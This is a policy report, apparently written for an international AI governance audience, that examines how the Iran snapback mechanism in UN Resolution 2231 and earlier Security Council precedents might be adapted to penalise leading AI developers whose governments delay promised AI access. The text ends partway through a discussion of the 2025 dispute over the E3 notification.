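# Snapback clauses and whether they could restrict leading AI developers that miss promised access deadlines

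## Promises of AI access and the problem of delay

A snapback clause reinstates suspended restrictions by a set date unless someone decides to keep them off. The best-known one, in UN Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015), threatened Iran with the return of sanctions. In principle, such a clause could also apply to a party that promised a benefit and did not deliver it on time. This might matter for advanced AI. Several proposed international agreements would have states without advanced AI accept limits in return for a promise of access, and the states making that promise would have reasons to delay. The bargain and the nuclear comparison behind it come from existing work, but no published proposal appears to attach a snapback clause to late access.

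### Access in return for restraint

Very few countries host the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identified the United States and China as the main hosts at the start of 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" partly as a country that hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model at the point of creation. A large market or an active regulator may still give such a country some influence over how companies deploy models there. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with too little computing power to count as frontier developers.

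A leading developer's *home government* is the government with legal authority over it. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leaders, and the United States is the home government of all four.

O'Keefe proposes an explicit trade. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and together stop non-members from undercutting either commitment, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits would compensate states for what they lose through regulation and nonproliferation. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of deployed models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, investment in their own skills and infrastructure, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. That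 penalty would hurt a country that imports the technology much more than the country that designs the chips and houses the developers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions based on a similar trade. An International AI Agency would write safeguards, check compliance and promote access, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state not found compliant. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

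*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version. Its draft treaty would also bind the leaders, through a *compute cap*, a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Training above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) would be illegal, and training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states might join for security and for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Trager and colleagues that uses trade as an inducement. An international body would certify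 states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

"Access" can mean several things. Dennis and colleagues distinguish sharing development resources, such as computing power and data, from sharing the use of finished systems and from sharing the money. A government can keep cash or a model it has downloaded, but access through a company's servers lasts only as long as the company and its home government allow. In 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier systems, according to the *Express Tribune*'s *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026).

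### The nuclear model

Belfield and O'Keefe both borrow from nuclear diplomacy. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 committed the United States to promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, put a related exchange into law. According to *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, states without nuclear weapons permanently renounced them and accepted IAEA safeguards in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a binding promise of good-faith disarmament talks.

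The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets firm dates for only one half of that exchange.

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | States without nuclear weapons | At once |
| To accept IAEA safeguards (Article III) | States without nuclear weapons | Talks begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or on joining for later members; the agreement takes effect within 18 months of the start of talks |
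| To facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) | All parties, with a further duty to co-operate on those able to help | No date |
| To make benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available (Article V) | All parties | No date for the benefits; talks begin "as soon as possible" |
| To negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI) | All parties, though only the nuclear-weapon states have arsenals to give up | "At an early date" |

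The restricted states had some leverage at first, because Article X provided for a conference, 25 years after the treaty took effect, to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for further fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given them a regular occasion to ask whether the promises had been kept. In May 1995 the parties chose indefinite extension. That left a review conference every five years, and the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. The last one failed over wording on Iran. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the drafts had already lost much of their language about the nuclear-weapon states, including the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons.

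BASIC complains that "demands for restraint travel only in one direction" while the other side stalls. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on non-proliferation impressive, with far fewer nuclear-armed states than analysts feared in the 1960s. This combination is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the treaty. The non-nuclear states largely kept their word for half a century while disarmament lagged, so the nuclear-armed states that had promised it faced few consequences for delaying. A leading AI state could conclude that it can delay promised access in the same way.

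The missing dates may not fully explain these failures. Disarmament depends on what rivals do, and a deadline would not have made Washington and Moscow trust each other. The promise of peaceful nuclear technology is a closer match for AI access, and its record is mixed. O'Keefe concedes that some in the Global South feel the nuclear programmes fell short of their aspirations. The *Express Tribune* essay, written from Pakistan after decades of American sanctions over the country's nuclear programme, is harsher: "Expertise was never really shared. It was leased."

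The analogy has other limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that those conditions do not yet exist for AI. O'Keefe adds that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. This makes access to AI more valuable to the states that lack it, and probably makes access easier to deliver in dated instalments than disarmament was.

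### Why the promising side can wait

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that it either cannot go back on its word or would lose by doing so. An undated promise of access hardly meets that definition. The restricted state acts first, for example by admitting inspectors to its data centres or dropping a plan for a large training run. The leading state then has most of what it wanted from the deal, but it still has to provide access, which means giving up computing capacity that paying customers would use or some of its technical lead. Each month of delay postpones that loss and keeps its lead intact.

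The restricted state, meanwhile, cannot just resume from its earlier position. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months, and sees this as a reason to expect export controls to work. The same obsolescence would hurt a state that stopped buying chips in exchange for access that never came. After three years of waiting, its hardware would be old and the frontier would have advanced.

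Delay can also look like caution. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a recipient defect from the agreement and keep computing hardware or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The worry is reasonable, but governments that want to stall will cite it too, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them from governments that are sincerely worried.

The incentive to delay access is not absolute. AI companies want foreign customers, and Dennis and colleagues accept that markets alone might spread the benefits widely enough to make formal sharing unnecessary. Competition between the United States and China also discourages delay. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members and pledged 5,000 training and seminar places to developing countries, so a state tired of waiting for the United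 States can turn to China. But this pressure depends on the two countries remaining rival suppliers. A coalition under joint US and Chinese leadership, as Scher and colleagues propose, would remove much of it.

Many of the restricted states may also give up little by accepting restraint today, which leaves them little to bargain with. Belfield projects that frontier training runs by 2030 would require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford, let alone most governments. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in a different position, and Belfield expects them to chafe at limits.

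Treaty drafters can penalize delay in several ways. The side that promised access could deposit money or computing capacity and forfeit it if it is late, or it could owe damages for every month of delay. The restricted side could instead gain the right to withdraw from its own limits. This report examines a fourth remedy, in which restrictions fall automatically on the side that is late.

### The terms, in an everyday case

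Suppose a town makes its bars close at ten, and one bar wants to stay open until two. The neighbours agree, the licensing committee suspends the rule, and the owner promises to pay for soundproof windows across the street by 1 June. The bar makes money from the late hours from the first evening. The windows would only cost the owner money, and 1 June passes without them. If the neighbours' only remedy is to ask the committee for a new vote, they may well lose, because most members like the bar and the taxes it pays.

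With a snapback clause in the licence, any neighbour may send the committee a notice that the windows are missing. The notice is the *trigger*, the act or finding that starts a clock. After thirty days the ten o'clock rule returns, unless the committee votes unanimously to keep it off. Its return is the *default outcome*, what happens if nobody reaches a decision before the clock runs out. The owner's friends on the committee cannot stop the rule from returning if even one member sides with the neighbours.

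A *sunset clause* ends a restriction or a right on a fixed date, whatever anyone has or hasn't done by then. If the ten o'clock rule lapses on 31 December, an owner only has to wait until New Year. AI treaties could have the same problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a fixed time limit is trivial to verify, but that developers who felt sure the limits would lapse could spend the interval preparing for a burst of development.

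In the AI version, a leading developer is the bar, and its home government is the committee members who vote in the bar's favor. The windows are access to models or computing power, due by an *access deadline*, the date by which a state or developer has promised others a defined use of advanced AI. A compute cap might serve as the ten o'clock rule. The analogy is imperfect because no authority has the power over the United States or China that a town has to shut a bar. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI treaty could not halt one another's development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The wording of the clause therefore has to account for the home government from the start. If the promised access has not arrived by a stated date, can restrictions fall on the leading developers without a new decision that their home governments could block?

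## How the Iran snapback was built

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted sanctions to return if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new Security Council decision to impose them. So the negotiators arranged for the sanctions to return without a new decision.

### The bargain and its dates

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. They required Iran to stop enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Four also imposed sanctions, which grew to include asset freezes, an arms embargo, and bans on nuclear and missile trade.

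On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and limits on its nuclear work, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the UN Security Council that Iran would give up two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

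The governments most worried about Iranian cheating could not be sure that the UN Security Council would vote for new sanctions later. The law professor Jean Galbraith explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015) that the negotiators therefore insisted on a clause that any one participant could use to bring the old sanctions back. The Council wrote the clause into *Resolution 2231* (2015), which all fifteen members supported.

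| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and the six powers conclude the JCPOA |
| 20 July 2015 | The Security Council endorses it in Resolution 2231 |
| 18 October 2015 | "Adoption Day": the deal takes effect |
| 16 January 2016 | The IAEA verifies Iran's first steps, and the old UN sanctions resolutions end |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal |
| 14 January 2020 | France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3") start the deal's dispute procedure against Iran |
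| 28 August 2025 | The E3 notify the Security Council |
| 28 September 2025 | The old resolutions return |
| 18 October 2025 | "Termination Day": Resolution 2231 would have expired if nobody had used the clause |

Adoption Day came 90 days after the Council's vote (Wisconsin Project, *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect*, 2015). Termination Day was set for ten years after Adoption Day.

### From complaint to restored sanctions

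Under paragraphs 5 and 7 of Resolution 2231, seven earlier resolutions, including those that imposed the sanctions, ended without a second Council vote as soon as the IAEA reported that Iran had completed a list of nuclear steps. The Council formally terminated these resolutions, but paragraph 12 allows six of them to apply again "in the same manner" as before. Because their text already existed, nobody would have to negotiate new sanctions during a crisis.

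The process for restoring the sanctions begins with a complaint. Suppose France complains on 1 March, the other states use all the time they have, and nobody agrees to extend a deadline.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | France takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, where all the participants sit |
| 15 | 16 March | The Commission's time runs out. The case can go to foreign ministers, to a three-person Advisory Board, or to both |
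| 30 | 31 March | The ministers' and the Board's time runs out |
| 35 | 5 April | The Commission finishes considering the Board's opinion, and France notifies the Security Council |
| 45 | 15 April | If no Council member has submitted a draft resolution to continue the relief, the Council's President must do so |
| 65 | 5 May | The time for a vote ends. Unless the Council has adopted the draft, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time |

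This matches Galbraith's count of at least 65 days. The first 35 come from paragraph 36 of the JCPOA and the last 30 from the resolution. The participants can extend the time allowed for the Commission and the ministers by consensus. That requires the complainant's agreement, so Iran could not prolong the talks alone. The talks were extended after the E3's complaint of January 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, a chart of the procedure, records one extension on 23 January and an indefinite one on 4 February.

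No neutral body decides whether Iran has broken the deal. The closest is the Advisory Board, which has one member from each side of the dispute and a third who is independent, but its opinion is not binding. If France is not satisfied with the outcome and considers the breach "significant non-performance", it can notify the Security Council. Paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only that the notifying state "believes" the breach meets that description. The JCPOA says the notification should also describe the state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, while the resolution only encourages participants to use that procedure.

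The notification triggers the snapback, and the 30-day clock starts when the Council receives it. Iran's supporters cannot avoid a vote by declining to submit a draft resolution, because the President must then submit one. Under paragraph 12, sanctions return if the Council "does not adopt" a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, whether because of a veto, too few votes or no vote at all. They return at the end of the thirtieth day, even if the Council votes early.

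France could still call the process off by telling the Council, within the thirty days, that the parties have resolved the issue. Under paragraph 13 the relief would then continue. Only the notifying state can do this, which gives it a month to bargain with Iran before the deadline. The Council can also "decide otherwise", but France could veto that decision. Germany is in a weaker position because it can send a notification but has no veto. To block the draft, it would need a permanent member to vote against it or at least seven of the fifteen members to withhold their support.

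As a JCPOA participant state, Iran could in theory also have notified the Council that the United States was failing to lift sanctions as promised. But every restriction on the list applied to Iran, so it would only have brought sanctions back on itself. Its practical remedy was to stop carrying out its own side of the deal. The negotiators would have needed a second list, of restrictions on the states that had promised relief, to threaten those states. An AI agreement that penalised late access would also need a list of restrictions on the party that had promised the access.

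### The same veto with opposite results

A substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Resolution 2231 left this rule in place but had the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, instead of whether to reimpose them.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Vote under paragraph 11 |
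|---|---|---|
| The draft would | Put sanctions on Iran | Keep sanctions off Iran |
| One permanent member vetoes it | Sanctions stay off | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members support it | Sanctions stay off | Sanctions return |
| The Council never votes | Sanctions stay off | Sanctions return |
| Nine or more support it, with no veto | Sanctions begin | Sanctions stay off |

In an ordinary vote, Russia's veto is enough to protect Iran. Under the clause, the veto is useless to Russia because blocking the draft, which would keep the sanctions lifted, would help to restore them. If Russia votes in favour, the United Kingdom or France can still veto the draft. *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact on the veto?* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) calls the arrangement a "mirror image" of the usual one. Some diplomats called it "reversing the power of the veto".

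The Council had used reversed defaults before, on smaller matters. Its sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. To avoid this, a few committees have sometimes treated a proposal as adopted unless all members agreed to reject it. Resolution 2231 contains another reversed default, which favoured trade with Iran. When the Joint Commission recommended approving a sale of nuclear-related goods, paragraph 16 made the approval automatic unless the Council passed a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

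John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected in August 2015 that the snapback set a precedent others could use to defeat the vetoes of all five permanent members, "especially the United States". Sievers and Daws reply that the clause was part of a substantive resolution, which any of the five could have vetoed, and that a future clause would almost certainly need the same consent. They are right about how a clause is adopted, but Bolton had a point about what happens afterwards, because a permanent member that accepts such a clause gives up its power to block the result.

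None of these writers discusses AI, but both parts of their argument apply to it. If the Council adopted a clause of this kind against the United States or China, that country could no longer use its veto to block the restrictions on its own developers, but it could veto the clause at the start. The Council also discouraged copying by stating in paragraph 27 that the JCPOA's provisions set no precedent "for any other State". This is hardly a legal obstacle to a new agreement whose parties want a similar clause, but a reluctant government could cite it.

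### Existing contracts and the ten-year limit

If sanctions on Iran return, Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231 protects existing contracts from retroactive effect, provided that the work is consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and the earlier resolutions. The last condition removes much of the protection. For example, selling Iran a machine that the earlier resolutions banned might have been legal in 2017, but delivering it after a snapback would arguably not meet that condition.

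Under paragraph 15, the Council will not impose retroactive measures on anyone for business that was lawful while the sanctions relief lasted, and it encourages states to reduce any unintended harm. Paragraph 28 allows a person or company under sanctions to make payments due under a contract that predates its listing, subject to conditions. In paragraph 29, the Council urges states to ensure that Iran cannot claim compensation for contracts that the sanctions stopped. These terms protect past business but may not protect unfinished projects.

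The snapback also had a sunset clause. Under paragraph 8, all of Resolution 2231, including the snapback, would have expired ten years after Adoption Day. The old resolutions would have remained terminated, and the Council would have closed its file on Iran's nuclear programme. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, interviewed in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), explains that Iran valued the closure because it wanted other countries to see it as a normal member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

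Because the snapback power expired on 18 October 2025, Iran had a reason to wait and the other side had a reason to act before then. A government starting with a fresh complaint had to begin by about 13 August to fit in the full 65 days. The E3 had made their complaint in 2020 and sent their notification on 28 August, with 51 days left. Davenport thought that if they had let the date pass, the Council would have been unlikely to put new pressure on Iran unless Iran openly moved towards a weapon.

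Once the clause has brought back the old resolutions, paragraph 9 cancels the ten-year termination, and those resolutions have no fixed end date. To lift the sanctions a second time, the Council would have to pass a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The E3's notification came when the sanctions relief was about to become permanent, and the sanctions it restored might last indefinitely.

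### The reverse veto

The legal scholar David Caron described this difficulty in 1993. A Council resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council passes another to end it, so any permanent member can prolong it with a veto. Caron called this power the *reverse veto*. After the first Gulf war, the United States used it to stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq. The reverse veto also protected the war's resolutions from repeal, and the American government later cited them to justify the second Gulf war. The same power put pressure on the negotiations with Iran, because the United States could have blocked any end to the existing UN sanctions.

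Caron's remedy was for a resolution to include an easier voting rule for ending it. A large majority of the Council could then end the resolution over a permanent member's objection, and the elected members would gain influence. In a post titled *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015), Galbraith recalls that Caron suggested the idea to a lawyer at one permanent member's mission and got a "quick and dismissive" reaction.

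Twenty-two years later, the Council adopted something close to Caron's method but gave the power to different states. Caron wanted a broad majority to be able to end sanctions, while Resolution 2231 has a special rule that lets one permanent member end sanctions *relief* alone. The term "reverse veto" also fits here, because a veto against continued relief brings restrictions back, just as a veto against repeal keeps them in place.

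### Why reluctant states might agree

Galbraith calls such a clause a "trigger termination", meaning that it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Its drafters have to choose who can trigger it, what standard that actor must apply, and how long the termination takes. In the Iran case, any JCPOA state can trigger it if that state believes there has been significant non-performance, and the termination takes thirty days. Drafters can trade these choices against one another. Galbraith suggests that a clause the Secretary-General could use with wide discretion and a week's delay might be about as easy to activate as one requiring two permanent members, a specific finding and two months. The Secretary-General's version might also seem more legitimate.

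The main political argument for snapback clauses is that they help win votes for a deal when it is signed. A government that doubts a deal will hesitate to vote for it if other states can later keep it bound to the deal. A trigger gives that government a way out, so the deal's supporters may accept one in exchange for its vote. A sunset clause also offers a way out, but only on the chosen date. The holder of a trigger can act whenever the standard is met, and until then the threat gives it influence over how others carry out the deal. Barack Obama used this argument at home in August 2015, telling Americans that "America can trigger snapback on our own".

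This explains a doubtful Council member's agreement better than it explains Iran's. Iran presumably preferred relief that could be revoked to no relief. A leading AI state would be harder to persuade, because it would start with no sanctions to escape. The states giving up their own AI development are in the doubtful position that Galbraith describes. A trigger could make their early sacrifice less risky, but the leading states would grant one only if they wanted those states' signatures enough.

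Galbraith does not expect triggers as easy to use as the one in the Iran deal to become normal. Strong supporters of a resolution may prefer no resolution to one that a single state can end, and a government with doubts about the resolution may trade the trigger away for some other concession. States may also hesitate to use a trigger they have, because a state that acts alone faces a heavy political backlash. The waiting period can also do harm. If a resolution authorising force were due to end in sixty days, the countries fighting under it might escalate to finish in time.

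Legal scholars disagree about whether the Council may delegate this power. Danesh Sarooshi has argued that only the Council can decide that a threat to peace is over. Galbraith answers that ending exceptional measures is a more modest power than creating them, and should be easier to delegate. That argument fits the Iran resolution less well than most, because ending Iran's sanctions relief brought exceptional measures back. Galbraith also argues, more convincingly, that a state with a trigger can perform only one act, with consequences the Council has written in advance, whereas a state with permission to use force can exceed it in unpredictable ways.

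She still wants protection against arbitrary use and thinks Resolution 2231 has just enough. The notifying state must hold its belief in good faith. If it plainly does not, other governments could treat the notification as invalid and refuse to restore the sanctions. That protects the accused state but also gives any government that dislikes the result an argument for ignoring it.

### Earlier clauses that relied on an official

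Resolution 2231 appears to be the first to give individual states the power to end a resolution's provisions. In the earlier cases that Galbraith lists, the Council relied on a report from the UN Secretary-General.

The closest precedent for the Iran clause comes from the war in Bosnia. The government in Belgrade had decided to close its border with Bosnia to everything except food, medical supplies and clothing. In response, the UN Security Council offered in *Resolution 943* (1994) to suspend some of its sanctions, including those on passenger flights, a ferry to Italy, and sporting and cultural exchanges, for an initial 100 days. The suspension would start only after the Secretary-General reported that the chairmen of an international peace conference had certified the closure. Further reports were due every 30 days, or immediately if there was evidence that Belgrade was not keeping the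 border closed.

If the Secretary-General reported a failure, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise. This snapback clause came two decades before Iran's. A permanent member friendly to Belgrade could not have kept the sanctions from returning on its own, because another permanent member could have vetoed the decision to stop them. The delay was about a week, compared with thirty days in Iran's case, and no government had to make a formal accusation.

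The other two cases used an official's report to end restrictions. Under the UN Security Council's Resolution 1021 (1995), the arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia would end in stages, starting ninety days after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia had signed their peace agreement. The first stage would lift most of the embargo. Resolution 1267 (1999) would have ended certain sanctions on the Taliban once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him, but they never handed him over.

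A signature or a handover is easy to confirm, but it takes more judgement to decide whether a border is "effectively" closed, and still more to decide whether there has been "significant non-performance" of a long nuclear agreement. An official is less likely than a rival government to act out of self-interest, but Galbraith notes that a strict standard such as the one for the Taliban leaves whoever applies it little bargaining power. The Iran negotiators used both methods. Iran needed a report from the IAEA to obtain sanctions relief, and could lose that relief if one government believed Iran had broken the deal.

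The term "JCPOA participant State" proved less clear than "Secretary-General". In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use the clause as a participant.

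## Who could trigger it: the disputes of 2020 and 2025

Once the Security Council had a valid notification from a "JCPOA participant State", the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But Resolution 2231 did not assign anyone to decide whether a notification was valid, and governments disputed this twice. In 2020 the United States sent a notification, and almost every other Council member rejected it. In 2025 the E3 sent one, and the Council split over whether it was valid.

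### The American attempt in 2020

The argument began months before the notification. In January 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) cited a *New York Times* report that John Bolton thought the United States could still start the process, although it had left the deal in May 2018. European governments disagreed. Bolton, who had since served as President Trump's national security adviser, had attacked the clause in 2015 as a threat to the American veto but now considered it useful.

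UN limits on Iran's trade in conventional arms were due to end on 18 October 2020. The Trump administration wanted to keep them and first tried to extend them indefinitely through an ordinary resolution. On 14 August, only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in supporting it (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, 2020, *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*). China and Russia voted against it, and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's "significant non-performance". A successful snapback would have restored the arms embargo and the other sanctions without requiring the votes the United States had failed to win.

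*Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020) sets out the American ambassador's legal case. Paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 names eight "JCPOA participants", including the United States, and Craft called this list "fixed in content and fixed over time". The Council could have limited the trigger to states "currently" taking part in the deal, or to states keeping their own promises, but it did neither. It did limit the trigger in paragraph 11 to a "participant *State*", which excludes the European Union. Craft took this as proof that the drafters had considered who should hold the trigger and had made the only exception they wanted.

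She compared the list with a 2020 resolution on Mali, which defines "the Malian parties" as the government and two coalitions of armed groups. Only the Council can change that definition, so no single country can announce that one of the three is no longer a Malian party.

Craft then argued that the American exit made no difference. She described the JCPOA as a political arrangement without legal force, which any participant could stop carrying out without breaking international law. The right to trigger the snapback came from the resolution, a separate document, so leaving the deal could not remove it. On this view the United States had broken no legal obligation, which was also her answer to critics who said that a state loses its rights under an arrangement it has broken. She added that the same critics were content to let Iran keep the resolution's benefits despite arms transfers that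 violated it.

Craft's reading of the text is stronger than its reception suggests, because paragraph 11 does not provide for a listed state to drop off the list. But it has the strange result that a government that had left the deal could end it for everyone who had stayed. "Participant" also ordinarily means someone who takes part, and paragraph 10 lists those governments to encourage them to settle their disputes through the JCPOA's procedures, which the United States had abandoned.

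On the day of Pompeo's notification, the E3 wrote to the Council that the notification was not "effective". According to Gowan and colleagues, thirteen of the fifteen Council members refused in writing to recognise the claim, including America's closest allies and its main rivals. In a later letter, reported by Crisis Group, the E3 added that an American snapback "would be incapable of legal effect". Russia and China sent their own objections the next day.

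Those refusals affected the procedure. If no member submitted a draft, the Council's President had to, but only if a valid notification had arrived. Indonesia held the presidency in August and Niger in September. American diplomats lobbied both to submit a draft, which the United States planned to veto, and neither agreed. The United States did not strictly need the vote, but some diplomats thought it wanted one to make the process look more legitimate. On 31 August it vetoed an Indonesian resolution on counter-terrorism, which other members took partly as a reprimand.

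António Guterres, the Secretary-General, also declined to rule on the claim, telling Council members that they "need to interpret their own resolution". His inaction still had practical effects. UN staff help to run sanctions regimes, and Guterres could have tried to re-form the panel of experts that had monitored breaches until 2015. Because he did not, the existing arrangements stayed in place, and Gowan and colleagues expected opponents of the American position to cite this as proof that the claim had no force. They found no person or body in the UN system that could decide the question. The International Court of Justice might have given an opinion if the Council had asked, but that could have taken months, and the snapback period lasted thirty days.

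The United States considered the sanctions restored from 20 September 2020. Nearly everyone else acted as though they had not been, and the arms restrictions lapsed in October. In February 2021 the new Biden administration withdrew the notification.

### The European notification in 2025

The E3 had never left the deal, and their complaint of January 2020 was still open. On 9 June 2025 they told the Council that they would consider using the clause if there was no satisfactory new agreement (United Nations' *Letter dated 9 June 2025 from the representatives of France, Germany* (2025)). Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran stopped co-operating with the IAEA's inspectors.

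In July the E3 offered to postpone the clause's expiry once, by up to six months. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Iran had to resume direct talks with the United States without preconditions, return to its legal duties on inspections, and address its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The delay would have preserved the threat of snapback beyond 18 October while the talks continued. In a joint letter of 8 August, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (2025), the three foreign ministers warned that without a postponement or a solution by the end of the month, they would be ready to trigger snapback.

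They chose that deadline partly because Russia would take over the Council's presidency in October, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). A notification at the end of August allowed the thirty days to end before then. The presidency might matter because two presidents had declined to start a vote in 2020.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, writes that the E3 have lost any right to use the clause |
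| 24–28 August | Russia, later joined by China, circulates drafts of a six-month extension |
| 25 August | Talks in Geneva between Iran and the E3 end without agreement |
| 28 August | The E3 notify the Council |
| 19 September | A draft to continue sanctions relief fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | The Russian and Chinese extension fails by the same count |
| 28 September, midnight GMT | The sanctions return, according to the E3 |
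| 18 October | Resolution 2231 expires, according to China, Iran and Russia |

After the Geneva meeting, Iran announced that inspectors were back in the country and had visited Bushehr, its working nuclear power plant. Davenport (2025) notes in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that this apparently did not satisfy the Europeans. It was unclear whether inspectors would ever return to the bombed sites, and Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, had just called the nuclear issue "unsolvable".

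The E3's envoys in New York delivered their foreign ministers' notification in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025). Each country acted "individually" as a participant. This presumably protected them, because one valid notification is enough. An objection that applied only to Germany, for example, would have left the French and British notifications valid. The ministers promised to keep talking during the thirty days and to tell the Council if they resolved the matter.

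Russia and China also wanted a six-month delay, but on very different terms. Russia's first draft would have extended both the deal and the resolution to 18 April 2026 and barred the Council from considering their substance until then. Several members complained that this would prevent the use of snapback during the extension. Russia and China removed the passage, but their revised draft still required nothing from Iran in return, and Security Council Report expected other members to remain opposed for that reason.

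South Korea, as President in September, put forward the draft that the clause requires. According to the United Nations, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions off, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour and got four. The clause was meant to let one permanent member overcome the other fourteen members, but the relief would have ended even if France, the United Kingdom and the United States had abstained. The American representative told the meeting that the pre-2015 sanctions would now return at the end of the thirty days, which makes little sense if the United States had already restored them in 2020.

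A week later, the Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of sanctions also failed. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on Saturday 27 September (00:00 GMT on 28 September) (Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025)).

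Russia and China had voted for the draft of 19 September while insisting that no valid notification existed. If they were right, the clause strictly required no vote. Their votes look like a precaution, since passing the draft would have kept the sanctions from returning whether or not the notification was valid.

### Whether the E3 had skipped a step

Iran, Russia and China made three objections to the notification. The most technical was that the E3 had gone to the Security Council without finishing the dispute procedure in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, which goes through the Joint Commission, ministers and an Advisory Board. Iran International reports that the three countries' foreign ministers stated their position in a joint letter signed at a summit in Tianjin. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) quotes their conclusion that the E3's letter "cannot be regarded as a notification"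 by a participant.

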